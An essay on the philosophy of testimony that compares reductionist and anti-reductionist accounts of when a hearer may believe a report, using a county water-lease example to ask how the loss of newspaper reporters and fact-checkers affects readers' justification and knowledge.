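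Elizabeth Fricker argues that hearers must monitor speakers, meaning that they would notice signs of untrustworthiness if there were any. Most of this happens without conscious thought, and she does not ask hearers to vet everyone they meet. If no such signs appear, the hearer may take the speaker to be sincere, and to be competent on matters about which people are nearly always right, such as their own names, where they work, what they had for breakfast and familiar objects in front of them. To assume competence on other subjects, the hearer needs to know something about the speaker's abilities and circumstances.

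Adler doubts that Fricker's demand for monitoring differs much from the anti-reductionism she attacks. If monitoring means only that the hearer would notice a warning sign, an anti-reductionist can accept it, and if it takes special effort, people cannot do it in ordinary conversation. The two views still disagree about difficult subjects, such as the terms of a county's water contract, where Fricker does not let hearers presume that a speaker is competent.

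### Objections to reductionism

Tony Coady objects that reductionists argue in a circle. *A Defense of Reductionism about Testimonial Justification of Beliefs* (Shogenji 2006) presents his objection as a dilemma. If a hearer's evidence that testimony is reliable includes things that other people told her, she is relying on testimony to support testimony. If she uses only what she has observed herself, she has far too little evidence. Coady points out that many of us have never seen a baby born and most of us have never examined the circulation of the blood. Some reductionists reply that people avoid making false statements because doing so would damage their reputations and bring penalties. But hearers learned most of what they know about reputations and penalties from other people, so the dilemma applies to this reply too.

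Shogenji answers that the hearer can treat the credibility of testimony as a hypothesis and test it indirectly. Suppose she hears that it has snowed in Maine. She cannot go and look, but if the report is true, a train arriving from Maine should have snow on its roof. Let C be the hypothesis that testimony is generally credible, T that the report was made, and N that she sees snow on the roof. If C makes N more likely given T, so that P(N | C and T) > P(N | T), then N also makes C more likely given T, so that P(C | N and T) > P(C | T).

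She may know only from other people that the train comes from Maine. Shogenji replies that she need not assume they are right, because she can start from the fact that they said so and test their statement and the snow report together. Each such observation adds only a little support, but people make so many without noticing that the reply is convincing for testimony in general. It helps less with subjects where ordinary people rarely observe anything that would support or count against a report, such as most of what a county board does.

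Fricker avoids the circle differently, by refusing to justify all testimony at once. Adler adds that if we may not use past testimony to support our trust in testimony, it is hard to see why we may use past perception to support our trust in perception.

Young children raise a different difficulty, because a three-year-old has not lived long enough to confirm that her parents are usually right, yet it seems absurd to say that she is unjustified in believing them. Shogenji argues that she has more evidence than it seems. To learn what "bitter" means, a child has to notice that people use the word for things that taste bitter to her, which she could not do if they mostly used it falsely. The experience that teaches her the language is therefore also evidence that people tell the truth. Shogenji claims only that this evidence could justify her trust, and accepts that no small child reasons this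 way. Fricker later adopted a hybrid view, which keeps reductionism for adults but exempts young children from the requirement. Neither reply gives an adult reader much reason to believe a stranger's report about politics, since learning to talk gave her evidence mainly about everyday things.

Another familiar objection uses the case of a traveller who asks a stranger in an unfamiliar city where her hotel is. She knows nothing about him, but it seems reasonable to believe him. Shogenji thinks that her past experience with other people is reason enough. Fricker can say that the stranger seems sincere and that people usually know their own neighbourhoods, though Shogenji objects that relying on such default assumptions makes Fricker an anti-reductionist in practice. Adler notes that the traveller will probably recognise quickly whether the man is local. He also has little to gain by lying,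 and she will soon find out whether the hotel is there. Few readers of a news story about a distant government have these advantages.

The most damaging evidence against Fricker comes from psychology. She assumes that few people are expert liars and that insincerity very often shows in a speaker's manner. Michaelian's *In defence of gullibility* (2009) argues from research on lie detection that hearers who monitor speakers do no better than hearers who trust them blindly. If so, monitoring cannot supply the positive reasons Fricker requires. Michaelian agrees with her that hearers need such reasons, so he concludes that people have less justified belief from testimony than they suppose. He does not say they have none, because research on how people discover lies outside the laboratory is more encouraging. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia, other researchers dispute the pessimistic reading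 of the evidence. Even on Fricker's account, monitoring does little to reveal honest mistakes, because a person who sincerely believes something false shows no sign of lying.

### A track record from better-checked times

Suppose a reader has found her newspaper accurate for ten years. For a reductionist, that record is an obvious reason to believe the paper tomorrow. But during those years editors questioned the reporters and rivals looked for their mistakes, so the record reflects the checkers' work as well as the reporters'. If the checkers have since gone, the paper earned its record under conditions that no longer hold.

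Fricker argues that a theory of why a speaker says what she does predicts better than a record of past accuracy, and should prevail when the two conflict. In a footnote she recalls Bertrand Russell's chicken, which expects to be fed each morning because it always has been, until the day its feeder kills it. The chicken would have been less surprised if it had understood the feeder's intentions. Fricker does not discuss newspapers, but her argument applies well to them. A reader who understands that her paper was accurate partly because others checked it can lower her confidence when that checking weakens, before she sees any errors.

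She should still give the record some weight, because some of its accuracy came from the reporters' own honesty and skill. Hume attributes the reliability of testimony to good memory and an inclination to truth as well as the fear of shame, and a careful reporter may stay careful after her editor has left. The listener's confidence should clearly fall, but how far is a question about probability.

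Experience may also be slow to correct the reader. Most of the reports she can confirm for herself are of the kind Shogenji describes, such as a storm forecast, a road closure or a game score. A paper with no reporter at the county board can go on getting these right for years, and each correct report adds to her confidence in the whole paper, even though its coverage of the board may be getting worse. To avoid this misplaced confidence, she would have to judge the paper subject by subject, as Fricker recommends, and admit that she has no record to go by on some subjects.

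The problem of circularity gets worse as well. Readers learned which sources were reliable largely from the checkers, when a rival paper exposed an invented story or a fact-checker rated a claim false. Under the strict condition, such evidence counted only if the reader had reasons of her own for trusting the checkers. This implies that many readers lacked justification even when checking was strong, so the strict condition cannot explain what they have lost since. Fricker's condition explains the loss better, because it allows a reader to use one source's word about another. The checkers' verdicts gave her reasons while the checkers were working. If some stop, she has only their old verdicts, and fewer sources against which to test the checkers that remain. If she turns to what a paper says about its own standards, she is relying on the source she is trying to assess.

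Ten years without a scandal also give her weaker evidence that a paper is accurate than they did when rivals were looking for mistakes. If nobody is looking, there will probably be no scandal whether the paper is accurate or not.

Adler's list of background reasons for believing people suggests what a reductionist can still rely on when checking institutions weaken. He thinks the risk to their reputation strongly constrains speakers in institutions that can identify offenders. Gossip columnists, he suggests, would lose their jobs if the parts of their reports that anyone can easily verify were mostly wrong. This reason is weaker when fewer reports are checked, especially for claims that are hard to verify. Adler also says that people seldom have a motive to lie, and that hearers automatically reject wildly implausible statements, such as a report of snow on Miami Beach. Neither reason depends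 on journalists, but both are of limited use for public affairs, because officials and companies quite often gain from misleading people and a false report of a water lease sounds as plausible as a true one.

Finally, monitoring requires a speaker whom the hearer can observe or question. Newspaper readers could rarely do either with a reporter, and someone reading an unsigned web page does not even know who wrote it. If Michaelian is right, not seeing the writer's face matters little, because people are poor at judging honesty from faces. It matters more that the reader does not know who the writer is. If a neighbour had told her the same thing, she would know whether he had been at the meeting he described, whether he was usually right, and whether she could confront him the next week if he was wrong.

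### Justified doubt or general scepticism?

The resident who asked an AI assistant about the water lease has rather few positive reasons to believe its answer. She knows that most of what people tell her is true, but that generalisation covers everything from birthdays to rumours. If the writer of the linked page saw the board vote in person, the report would come close to the everyday matters on which Fricker presumes competence, but the resident doesn't know whether the writer was there. She has no track record by which to judge the page and cannot question whoever wrote it.

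Her best reason to trust the assistant's answer is her belief that the local paper would correct a false story. If her years of reading the paper justify that belief, it gives the answer some support, at least until she learns that the paper's one reporter missed the meeting. A strict reductionist would say the belief never gave much support, because she has never found out how well the paper covers the board.

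Under reductionism, then, the resident should not believe outright that the board has leased the system, but that gives her no reason to believe it has not. Like Hume's wise person, she can take the answer as making a lease more likely without treating it as settled. Fricker adds that people rightly want to know more about a speaker when a great deal depends on what he says. Mild confidence may be enough if the resident is only curious, but not if she is about to accuse the chairman of selling the county's water.

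Michaelian describes a pessimistic version of reductionism, associated with John Locke, that does lead to scepticism. It holds that beliefs from testimony need support from other sources and never get it, so none is justified. Other reductionists need not accept that conclusion, because weaker checking affects some subjects far more than others. The resident can still believe a neighbour about his job or a passer-by about the way to the station. But she is no longer justified in believing what she is told when the speaker may gain by misleading her, she cannot find out for herself and nobody else is checking.

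Fricker accepts this consequence in principle. She writes that in a community where people were less often sincere and right, knowledge from testimony would be harder to get and less widespread, though language might still thrive. The case of Bell, the Californian city where officials paid themselves enormous salaries after the local paper closed, suggests that doubt is sometimes justified. Residents who assumed that someone would have reported such pay had no good reason to think so. A critic will say that a theory asks too much if it leaves most citizens without justified beliefs about what their local government did last week. This criticism is stronger where officials are honest, because reductionism then deprives residents of many true beliefs. Reductionism also puts the burden of finding reasons for trust on people who may not know that anything has changed.

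A reductionist can still use what she knows about a source's incentives. If the board's chairman promised never to lease the water system and now admits that the board has leased it, the resident has good reason to believe him, because the admission hurts him. The same announcement from a candidate for his seat deserves less confidence. A denial from the chairman would also deserve little confidence, unless he expected someone to contradict him. To judge whether he expected that, the resident needs to know whether anyone still attends the board's meetings, and she has never had reason to ask.

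## May we believe what we are told until something counts against it?

Anti-reductionists think that the resident didn't need to ask. They think she may believe what people tell her, much as she may believe her eyes, without first proving those people reliable. Under the condition that the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy calls Presumptive Right, a hearer is justified in believing what a speaker says if she has no undefeated defeater indicating that the testimony is false or unlikely to be true.

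In *Social Knowledge and Social Norms*, the philosopher Peter Graham sets out the usual argument against requiring positive reasons to believe testimony even when nothing counts against it. The argument is that most of our beliefs from testimony are justified, but we have too few reasons of our own to justify them all. Like other critics of reductionism, Graham relies most on the case of young children.

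A reductionist can deny that most such beliefs are justified. This is hard to defend when a friend tells us about a holiday, but much easier when a county board tells us what it did last week with no one else present. So it matters where the right to believe people comes from. Closing every newsroom in the country might end a right that came from the way a society treats liars, but would not end one that came from human nature.

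### Where the right might come from

Thomas Reid, a Scottish contemporary of Hume, argued in his *Inquiry into the Human Mind* (1764) that God had given people two matching dispositions, one to speak the truth and one to believe what others say. He thought telling the truth takes no training, and even bad people lie only when something tempts them. Of the greatest liars he wrote that "where they lie once, they speak truth a hundred times". He also argued that if we learned from experience to believe others, belief would be weakest in small children and grow as they did (quoted in the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy). But children believe nearly everything at first, and experience makes them more careful. Most of Reid's modern followers appeal to evolution and culture instead of God.

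Reid's observation about children explains why we believe people, but believing them is reasonable only if he is also right that speakers tend to tell the truth. He accepts that they may lie when tempted, so his argument works best for testimony that never needed much checking. Few people are tempted to lie about the time of day, but a chairman who has promised never to lease the water system does have a temptation to lie, and the company that wants the lease may have one too.

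Coady, who accused reductionists of arguing in a circle, also tried to show that people could not have a practice of reporting unless their reports were reliable. He imagined Martians whose statements to one another about things out of sight are always false. A Martian would find these reports false when he checked them and be misled when he acted on them. He would know that his own reports were no better, and on matters he could not check, different speakers would contradict one another. Since he would have every reason to ignore what others said, Coady concluded that the Martians could not really be making reports. He also thought that no one could learn a language in a community whose reports were mostly false, because learners have to connect words with the things they stand for.

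Graham, in *Testimonial Entitlement and the Function of Comprehension*, adds a step that he thinks Coady left out, that people make reports largely to be believed and would stop if nobody believed them. Even with this step, he objects, the argument shows only that not all reports are false, not that most are true. The point about learning is limited too, because children learn many of their words from talk about things in front of them. A county's residents could understand each other while most of what they heard about the board was false.

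Tyler Burge grounds the right to believe what we are told in reason itself. His Acceptance Principle (1993) entitles a person to accept as true whatever is intelligible to her and presented as true, unless there are stronger reasons not to. Herbert (2025), in *Testimonial monitoring and the redundancy challenge*, explains that an entitlement supports a belief even if the believer does not understand the entitlement or know that she has it. Burge thinks we have the same kind of entitlement to rely on perception and memory. Very roughly, he argues that an intelligible message is a sign of a rational source, and reason is a guide to truth. If a stranger says that she grew up in Spokane and that the weather there is nothing like Seattle's, his principle lets you believe her, though you know nothing about her honesty. But liars can be rational too. Someone who stands to gain by misleading the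 county may reason very well about how to do it, and so produce a clear and well-written announcement.

Graham's own account starts from the function of our capacity to understand speech. A thing's function, he holds, is the effect that explains why things of its kind still exist. Hearts exist because earlier hearts pumped blood, so their function is to pump blood. Following the philosopher Ruth Millikan, he argues that hearers would have stopped believing assertions if they had never got true beliefs from them, and speakers would then have stopped making them. He concludes that our capacity to understand and filter what people say has the function of reliably producing true beliefs. When it works as it should, it gives some support to the beliefs it produces. Normal conditions are those in which a thing had the effect that explains why its kind still exists. For a heart, that means being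 inside a living body.

Filtering, in Graham's sense, means becoming less likely to believe a statement when something seems wrong with it. Children start filtering early. If someone calls a cup a dog, a 16-month-old pays the speaker extra attention, and an 18-month-old may correct him. By age four, children consider how confident a speaker sounds and whether he has been right before.

### The alien notebook

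Jennifer Lackey's best-known objection concerns someone who, on her way home, sees aliens drop a notebook. The notebook seems to be in English and to report that hungry tigers have eaten some of the aliens' friends. The finder has no evidence that the report is false, but also no reason to think it true, or even that the aliens use English words as we do. Presumptive Right seems to let her believe the report. Lackey thinks that would be irrational, and concludes that hearers need some positive reasons to believe what they are told.

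Some anti-reductionists disagree about the case. The Internet Encyclopedia also describes a parallel with sight. Someone suddenly finds himself in a strange place and sees objects through what looks like a window but could be a screen showing a magnified picture of something far away. If he may believe his eyes without evidence that it is a window, it is unclear why the reader of the notebook needs evidence about the aliens. But one could equally conclude that neither should believe anything yet.

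I expect most anti-reductionists would do better to say that the notebook's strangeness is a reason for doubt, and therefore a defeater.

 That reply has a price, because if an unfamiliar source is enough to create a defeater, many web pages come with one.

Sanford Goldberg describes a different kind of gullibility. His character Polyanna thinks the best of everyone. She has no reason to doubt what a certain speaker tells her, but she would have believed it even if she did. To exclude her, Goldberg and David Henderson require hearers to be alert to signs of trouble, so that they would respond to any defeaters. Hearers do not have to search for defeaters. Elizabeth Fricker had argued that an anti-reductionist could not require this much. The Internet Encyclopedia suggests that the remaining dispute may be largely about which views count as "anti-reductionism".

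Requiring alertness excludes Polyanna but helps little with the notebook, since its reader has no idea what a sign of trouble in alien writing would look like. Alertness also protects people less when they read news than when they talk to someone. Peter Lipton, whom Graham quotes, lists what usually makes a hearer stop and think: the claim contradicts something she firmly believes, other testimony contradicts it, or she has reason to worry about the speaker's competence or sincerity. Rival reporters and fact-checkers used to supply much of the contradicting testimony. Without them, an alert reader meets fewer defeaters, so she satisfies Presumptive Right more often just as the reports she reads may be getting worse.

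### A right that depends on catching liars

Grodniewicz argues in *Effective filtering* that we may believe what people assert because the risk of being caught makes lying uncommon. Checking directly affects that risk. He accepts the evidence that people detect lies with an accuracy of only around 54%, when guessing would give 50%, so we would probably miss any particular lie. But some hearers do sometimes catch a liar, and he thinks this creates enough risk to act as a general deterrent.

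Grodniewicz has ordinary hearers in mind, but a reporter at a board meeting deters lies in the same way, and she is more likely to publish what she finds. If nobody can catch false statements about the board, his argument gives residents little reason to presume that what they hear about it is true. Even when someone can catch them, the argument doesn't cover honest mistakes very well, because people who fear exposure are more careful but can still be wrong without knowing it.

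Herbert's argument reaches a similar conclusion. If a jar holds 90 red marbles and 10 blue ones, a person who picks blindfolded will usually get a red one without inspecting each marble. Likewise, if speakers are nearly always honest, a hearer who believes everyone will mostly be right. Herbert attributes this honesty to a social norm of telling the truth. Liars feel guilty, the people they deceive resent them, and others disapprove. A liar can feel guilty about a lie that nobody discovers, but nobody can resent him for it, so losing the checkers removes part of the pressure from other people while leaving guilt in place.

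A hearer may not notice that the mix of reliable and unreliable testimony has changed. Fricker describes Ella, a teenager who can tell when her friends are lying because they seldom do it and do it badly. She then moves to a school full of practised liars and can no longer tell. Ella at least knows that she has changed schools, whereas someone whose local paper has lost its reporters sees a front page that looks the same as before.

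### Is the loss of checkers a defeater?

Suppose the resident reads that papers like hers have lost most of their reporters. This could be an undercutting defeater, but it cannot be a rebutting one, because it is no evidence that the board has kept the water system. The defeat may also be only partial. Graham and Lyons, in *The Structure of Defeat*, allow for cases in which new information weakens a justification without destroying it.

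The news undercuts the resident's trust in a report if it gives her reason to think that reports of this kind are a poor guide to the truth. An anti-reductionist might object that the news defeats nothing, because her right to believe people never depended on an assumption about newspapers. But the visitor who saw red widgets in the factory had made no assumption about the lighting, and learning about the red lamps still undercut his belief.

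The loss of checkers does not defeat trust in every report. Thousands of readers can compare a storm forecast with the weather, and some news organisations still have editors and rivals. If the loss of checkers defeated trust in all news, it would also defeat trust in the news that checkers had been lost. It does affect reports where someone gains from a false account and nobody is likely to expose it, which reductionists would also have the resident doubt. Even there, national figures on newspaper jobs should lower her confidence only somewhat. Learning that her own paper's one reporter missed the meeting should lower it more. How much depends on how often unchecked reports turn out to be wrong, which the studies of newspaper closures did not measure.

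If the defeater is strong enough, she needs something to defeat it, such as a copy of the signed lease or an admission by the chairman. Either would give her a positive reason to believe this report, which is what reductionists require. So on poorly checked subjects, a well-informed anti-reductionist has to do nearly the same work as a reductionist.

### What she ought to have known

This seems to reward ignorance. A reader who finds out that her newspaper has stopped checking its stories may lose her right to believe it, while her neighbour, who never asks, keeps his. The Medill survey suggests that many people may be like the neighbour. At least on Herbert's reading, Burge accepts this consequence, because he says that a defeater must be available to the person whose belief it defeats.

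Lackey disagrees about people who have evidence and ignore it. In her example, a usually reliable optometrist wrongly tells Alice that her eyesight is almost useless. Alice refuses to believe him for no good reason, walks outside and sees a car accident. Her belief in the accident is true, but Lackey says it is unjustified because Alice ought to have believed the optometrist. Lackey calls what Alice ought to have believed a normative defeater. Graham and Lyons deny that normative defeaters exist. They prefer the philosopher John Pollock's account, in which reasons a person already has can defeat a belief without any appeal to duty. On either account, a reader who has noticed for a year that every local story carries the same byline may have a defeater, even if she has never drawn a conclusion from it.

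The case is harder if she has no such evidence but should have looked for it. In *Should have known*, Goldberg (2017) argues that a person should have known something if she doesn't know it and other people legitimately expect her to be in a position that requires knowing it. This can be true even if her evidence at the time gave her no way to know. A lawyer advising the county's residents on the lease should probably know whether anyone has verified the report, since her clients rely on her for that. Few people would expect the same of a merely curious resident.

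*Evidence You Should Have Had and Resistance* objects that an account based on social expectations lets bad social norms decide what people ought to know. If everyone in a town thinks it rude to question the board, for instance, nobody will expect anyone to find out whether reporters still attend its meetings. Goldberg can reply that only legitimate expectations count, but then he needs a standard of legitimacy other than what the town expects.

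### Are conditions still normal?

On Graham's theory, people can keep their entitlement to believe what they are told even when conditions stop being normal. He considers a brain in a vat that receives false experiences. Its capacities work as they should, just as a car's engine can run properly on a garage lift, so Graham holds that its beliefs keep their entitlement although they are false. The resident likewise keeps hers if she understands and filters the report properly, whatever has happened to the newspaper. But this entitlement gives her belief only some support, which may not be enough to justify it on balance.

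Whether conditions are abnormal depends on which history we look at. Long before newsrooms existed, people talked to one another, mostly to people they knew, so the loss of reporters cannot by itself make conditions abnormal for speech in general. But Graham also allows that cultural practices can have functions of their own. If people kept reading newspapers because editors and rival papers made the reporting fairly accurate, then normal conditions for newspaper reading include those editors and rivals, and a paper without them is outside those conditions, at least in its coverage of local government.

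The resident could also have a justified belief and still lack knowledge. Graham describes a man who visits his sick mother in hospital and correctly tells her that his son is well. He would have said the same if the boy were ill, to spare her the worry. She is justified in believing him, but Graham says that she does not know, because she could easily have been wrong. A newspaper that prints whatever the board announces puts its readers in her position, even when the announcement is true.

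### Asking more of the speaker, or more when the risk is high

Some philosophers reject the choice between the two theories. Smith, in *Doxastic Justification and Testimonial Beliefs*, argues that hearers cannot help drawing on their own memories and beliefs when someone tells them something, so anti-reductionists have to change their view or give it up. Lackey (2006), in *It takes two to tango*, argues that the speaker must be reliable and the hearer must have some positive reasons that do not come from testimony, though only enough to make it not irrational to rely on the speaker. The reader of the alien notebook does not meet the hearer's condition because she has no positive reasons, while a small child may have enough of them to learn from a reliable parent.

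On Lackey's view, checkers helped readers by making reporters more reliable. An editor who sent a reporter back to confirm a figure did this without readers having to do anything. When the editor leaves, a reader can have the same modest reasons as before but no longer be justified, because the reporter has become less reliable. A careful reporter might stay reliable without an editor, in which case her readers lose nothing. The theory gives readers little advice, though, because they usually cannot tell whether a reporter has become less reliable.

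*Looking Beyond Reductionism and Anti-Reductionism* (2018) argues that the right to believe people depends on what is at stake. Someone who asks a stranger the time needs much less support for believing the answer than a surgeon who consults a colleague before a dangerous operation. In ordinary cases, the hearer has a presumptive right to believe because the speaker is committed to a norm about what one may assert and the hearer understands that norm. When the practical risk is high, the hearer needs independent reasons to think that the speaker is especially qualified. In *Testing What's at Stake*, Croce and Poenicke also argue that stakes affect what a hearer needs, and that the standard versions of reductionism and anti-reductionism cannot account for this.

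Stakes can change how likely a report must be before we may believe it, even though they don't change how likely it is to be true. The proposal fits public affairs awkwardly for another reason. One resident's false belief about the lease does almost no harm, while the same false belief across a county can decide an election. If only her own risk counts, every voter may hold the report to a low standard. It can also be unclear who has made the commitment. A neighbour who says he was at the meeting has plainly vouched for what he tells her, but it is much less clear that anyone has vouched for an unsigned page.

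### The water lease again

Suppose the resident is only curious and has heard nothing about the newspaper's staff. We can set aside whether a machine can testify and treat the assistant's answer as passing on what the linked page says. Burge's principle lets her believe the board has leased the water system. Goldberg and Henderson would let her believe it too, provided she would have noticed if the page had concerned another county. On Graham's account she has some entitlement to believe it, but perhaps not enough. For Lackey, whether she may believe it depends on whether the writer of the page was reliable. Grodniewicz's argument supports her only if someone would probably have caught a false report, and Fricker would let her conclude at most that the lease is likely.

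These differences shrink once she learns that the paper's reporter was not at the meeting. Burge's principle still applies, but she now has a reason for doubt. Lackey would ask whether relying on the page is still rational. A reductionist would say that she has lost her best reason for believing it. Under any of these views she should become less confident and look for better evidence, such as the lease or the minutes of the meeting. She should certainly do so before accusing the chairman in public, because the 2018 proposal also withdraws the presumption in that case.

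They still disagree about a neighbour who reads the same answer, never hears about the reporter and has no role that obliges him to find out. On Burge's principle, he may keep believing in the lease. Fricker would say that he never had good enough reason to believe in it, and Lackey would say that whether he may believe in it depends on a writer whose name he does not know.

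## Can a belief lose its justification because other people stopped checking?

Suppose Beth, the resident in the water-lease example, and Anna, who lives in another county, each ask an AI assistant whether their county board has leased the water system. Anna's county has a well-staffed daily paper and a rival news site that both send reporters to the board's meetings. Both women get the same true answer, with links to pages that look alike, and neither has ever asked who checks the news where she lives. If Anna's report had been false, a reporter would probably have exposed it within days, whereas nobody would have noticed if Beth's had been false.

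Anna and Beth have the same evidence, reason in the same way and are both right. Internalists hold that what a person can reasonably believe depends only on what she can tell, so they consider Anna and Beth equally justified. Externalists hold that other facts can matter, including facts the believer cannot discover.

### Counting what other people do

Goldberg, who argued that people can be at fault for what they should have known, is also an externalist about testimony. As a process reliabilist, he thinks a belief's justification depends on how reliably it was formed. Reliabilists usually count only what happens in the believer's own mind, but in *Relying on Others* (2010) Goldberg also counts the thinking behind the speaker's testimony.

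Gerken (2012), in *Critical Study of Goldberg's Relying on Others*, explains the argument with two hearers. One believes a competent and sincere speaker, and the other believes a speaker who is trying to mislead him but accidentally says something true. Goldberg and his opponents agree that only the first hearer has knowledge. Goldberg also holds that the second hearer's belief is unjustified, because the process that produced it includes the speaker's unreliable thinking.

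He supports this by comparing testimony with memory. If someone guessed a date years ago and now remembers it perfectly, her belief is no better than the guess. Goldberg thinks testimony works the same way, since believing a speaker can be only as reliable as what the speaker contributes. Gerken has two doubts. A person who misremembers, or who remembers a bad guess, has made the mistake herself, whereas a deceived hearer has made none. Goldberg also wants to distinguish testimony from perception, but his widened category seems to include some perception, because what we believe we see depends on earlier processing in the perceptual system.

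Gerken's first doubt is serious if justification is a kind of credit a person earns. It matters less if we are asking how likely a belief formed in this way is to be true, which Beth's neighbours need to know before they rely on her word.

In Goldberg's best case, a normally reliable speaker glances at a familiar-looking object, some way off, partly hidden and in poor light, and sincerely says what it is. He is right, but his glance was not quite good enough for knowledge. Goldberg says that a listener who believes him doesn't know either, and that unreliable people around them can't be the explanation, since the people around them are reliable. Gerken replies that other reliabilists can explain the case as a one-time failure that prevents knowledge but not justification. Whoever is right, the speaker resembles a reporter at an understaffed newspaper. She may be honest and usually careful,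 but she hears the result of a vote over a bad audio feed while finishing another story, and no editor asks her to confirm it.

Counting the speaker's thinking doesn't yet count the thinking of the editor who would have asked questions or the rival who would have exposed a mistake. To include them, we need another of Goldberg's ideas, from his work on the division of epistemic labour, the way a community shares out the work of finding things out. *Deepfakes and the Epistemic Apocalypse* (Habgood-Coote 2023) explains it with instruments such as thermometers. Someone who reads a thermometer relies on the people who design, make and maintain thermometers, rather than on any one person, and she is entitled to expect them to do that work properly. Her belief about the temperature is justified if they do, and unjustified, even when true, if they don't.

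Beth is like someone reading a thermometer that happens to be right today but that nobody has tested for years. Anna is like someone getting the same reading from a thermometer that people test regularly. On this account, Anna's belief is better justified.

Few places are as clear-cut as these two counties, however, because most have a paper that still checks some things. According to Habgood-Coote, Goldberg does not say what happens when people only partly follow the norms of a practice. Habgood-Coote suggests that such a practice can still give important justification unless the violations are catastrophic. That seems sensible for a newspaper with one reporter, whose readers have lost only some of their justification.

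In *Testimonial reliance*, Goldberg (2022) continues to argue against theories that look only at the individual, holding that most mainstream theories of testimony cannot represent important features of our reliance on speakers. *Toward a Truly Social Epistemology* points out that he and Lackey still expect each hearer to assess speakers for herself. But Anna and Beth can do this equally well, so this requirement can't explain any difference between them.

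### "I would have heard about it by now"

People also depend on checkers when they draw conclusions from silence. Someone who has heard nothing about the president's death concludes that the president is alive, relying on newspapers, broadcasters and gossip in general. Goldberg's *If that were true I would have heard about it by now* (2011) examines this kind of reasoning. Whether the inference is sound depends on coverage, the probability that someone would report an event of a given kind if it happened.

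Pedersen and Kallestrup (2013), in *The epistemology of absence-based inference*, list five conditions that Goldberg thinks are enough for knowledge when the belief is also true:

- There is a source that would look into the matter.
- It would reliably find out the truth and report it.
- Enough time has passed for it to do so.
- The person has heard no such report.
- She would probably have come across the report if there had been one.

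Suppose that, before either board voted, Anna and Beth had each thought, "They can't have leased the water, or I'd have heard." Anna's reasoning would have been good, provided she follows the local news. Beth's would have failed at the start, because no one was looking into the matter. Even a county with a good reporter can fail the last condition if residents get their news from social media feeds that seldom carry her stories. Pedersen and Kallestrup agree with the philosopher Axel Gelfert that information must also spread beyond whoever first has it. If only the county clerk who files the lease knows about it, residents can infer nothing from not having heard of it.

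Pedersen and Kallestrup argue that when a source's coverage is good, a lack of evidence for a claim is evidence against it. Coverage of a subject is good if, for most claims p on that subject, a person has good evidence for p from the source if and only if p is true. Suppose she has no good evidence for p. Then p is probably false and not-p is probably true, so the same principle applied to not-p implies that she has good evidence for not-p. Pedersen and Kallestrup therefore think that Donald Rumsfeld, the American defence secretary, was probably wrong to answer critics of the Iraq war by saying that absence of evidence is not evidence of absence.

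The principle can fail because a source reports something false or because it leaves out something true. *Der Spiegel* made the first kind of error in December 2012, when it published an obituary of the elder George Bush online while he was still alive. A newspaper that has lost many of its reporters is more likely to make the second. Everything it prints about the board may be true, but it prints very little, so readers can trust its stories and should conclude almost nothing from the absence of one.

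The same reasoning supports beliefs about stories that did appear. Anna and Beth may each think, "If that page were wrong, someone would have corrected it by now." The thought is natural for both of them, but only Anna is right, and nothing Beth has experienced would show her that the reasoning no longer holds. The weight silence deserves can be calculated for a given level of coverage, and it is zero where nobody is checking.

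### A county full of fake barns

In Alvin Goldman's fake-barn example (1976), a driver sees a barn from the road and believes it is one. Unknown to him, the area is full of painted fronts that look exactly like barns, and he happens to be looking at the only real barn. His belief is true and his eyesight is fine. Most philosophers have still said he doesn't know it is a barn, because he could so easily have been looking at a fake.

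Gerken separates three kinds of reliability in this case. Recognising barns by sight works well in most places, so the driver's belief is justified. It works badly on this stretch of road, so he lacks knowledge. It happened to work on this occasion, so his belief is true. In his earlier book *Anti-Individualism*, Goldberg also says that a belief from testimony is knowledge only if its truth is not an accident, and he takes this to mean that a reliable process produced the belief.

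A lack of checkers does not by itself create false reports, so Beth's situation may differ from the driver's. If everyone who writes about her county board is careful and honest, there may be no false reports for her to believe. Her county is then more like one where anybody could put up a fake barn overnight and nobody would take it down. Whether she knows depends on whether anyone has a reason to publish a false report, as the company that wants the lease or a candidate who wants the chairman's seat may. On a subject that is easy to get right and that nobody gains by lying about, Beth may know as much as Anna does.

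Unlike a barn, a report has an author, who may be good even if all the others are bad. If the writer of Beth's page sat through the vote and would never have published otherwise, Beth's belief is securely connected to the event. One can then argue that she knows, because she relied on a source that would not have misled her. One can also argue that she doesn't, because she would have believed a bad page just as readily, as the driver would have believed in a painted barn. I find the second argument more convincing here because the assistant chose the page for her. If it could easily have linked to a false one, she got the careful writer by luck.

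Closing a newsroom can deprive readers of knowledge without changing anything in their heads. Suppose Beth's paper dismisses its political reporters in January, and people with something to gain start putting out false stories about the board. In February she reads a true story about the board and believes it for the same reasons that would have given her knowledge in December, but she may not know that it is true.

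### What Beth can tell

An internalist will say that Beth was unlucky but her belief is no less reasonable. In an example from Frederick Schmitt, which Gerken discusses, a doctor tests a patient thoroughly for strep throat and tells him he has it. In a second version, the doctor only appears to test thoroughly and is actually guessing. Schmitt thinks the patient is equally justified in both cases. It would be odd to tell the patient that he should have been less confident, since he had no way of finding out that the doctor was guessing.

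The same goes for advice. "Believe a report only if someone would have caught the error if it were false" is good advice for anyone who can tell whether someone would have caught it. Beth can't follow it because she can't tell, at least not from the assistant's answer.

Goldberg replies that Schmitt's verdict rests only on the patient's inability to distinguish the two cases, and that it breaks the link between justification and truth. That break seems tolerable for one patient with one bad doctor, but it is harder to accept for a whole county. If the press collapsed and false reports multiplied, an internalist would have to say that residents who noticed nothing were as reasonable as ever, even if most of their beliefs about the county were now false. That may be a fair judgment of the residents, but it fails to capture how much less reliable their beliefs have become.

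Gerken shows that one can agree with Schmitt about the doctor without being an internalist. Believing doctors about medical matters is reliable in a society where doctors are generally reliable, and one doctor who guesses does not change that. The patient's belief is therefore justified by a fact about his society, whether or not he knows it. Gerken offers this as a defence of ordinary reliabilism against Goldberg, but it does little to help Beth. Her case is like one in which most of the doctors in town have stopped running tests. If enough reports there were false, believing them would no longer be reliable, and her justification would be weaker on Gerken's version too.

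How much weaker Beth's justification is depends on how large an area we count. Believing news reports may still be fairly reliable across the country, but it may not be for news about the board in Beth's county. Reliabilists have no agreed way of deciding how broadly to describe the process that produces a belief. This is the generality problem, which Goldberg sets aside. A narrow description is the natural choice for Beth, since a county's news about its own board depends almost entirely on who is reporting there.

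It is also hard to keep the two women's evidence the same for long. Over a year Anna will see corrections, follow-up stories and disagreements between the two news organisations, while Beth will see only one version of everything. Internalists can then say that Beth's beliefs have weaker support because she has seen fewer independent reports that agree.

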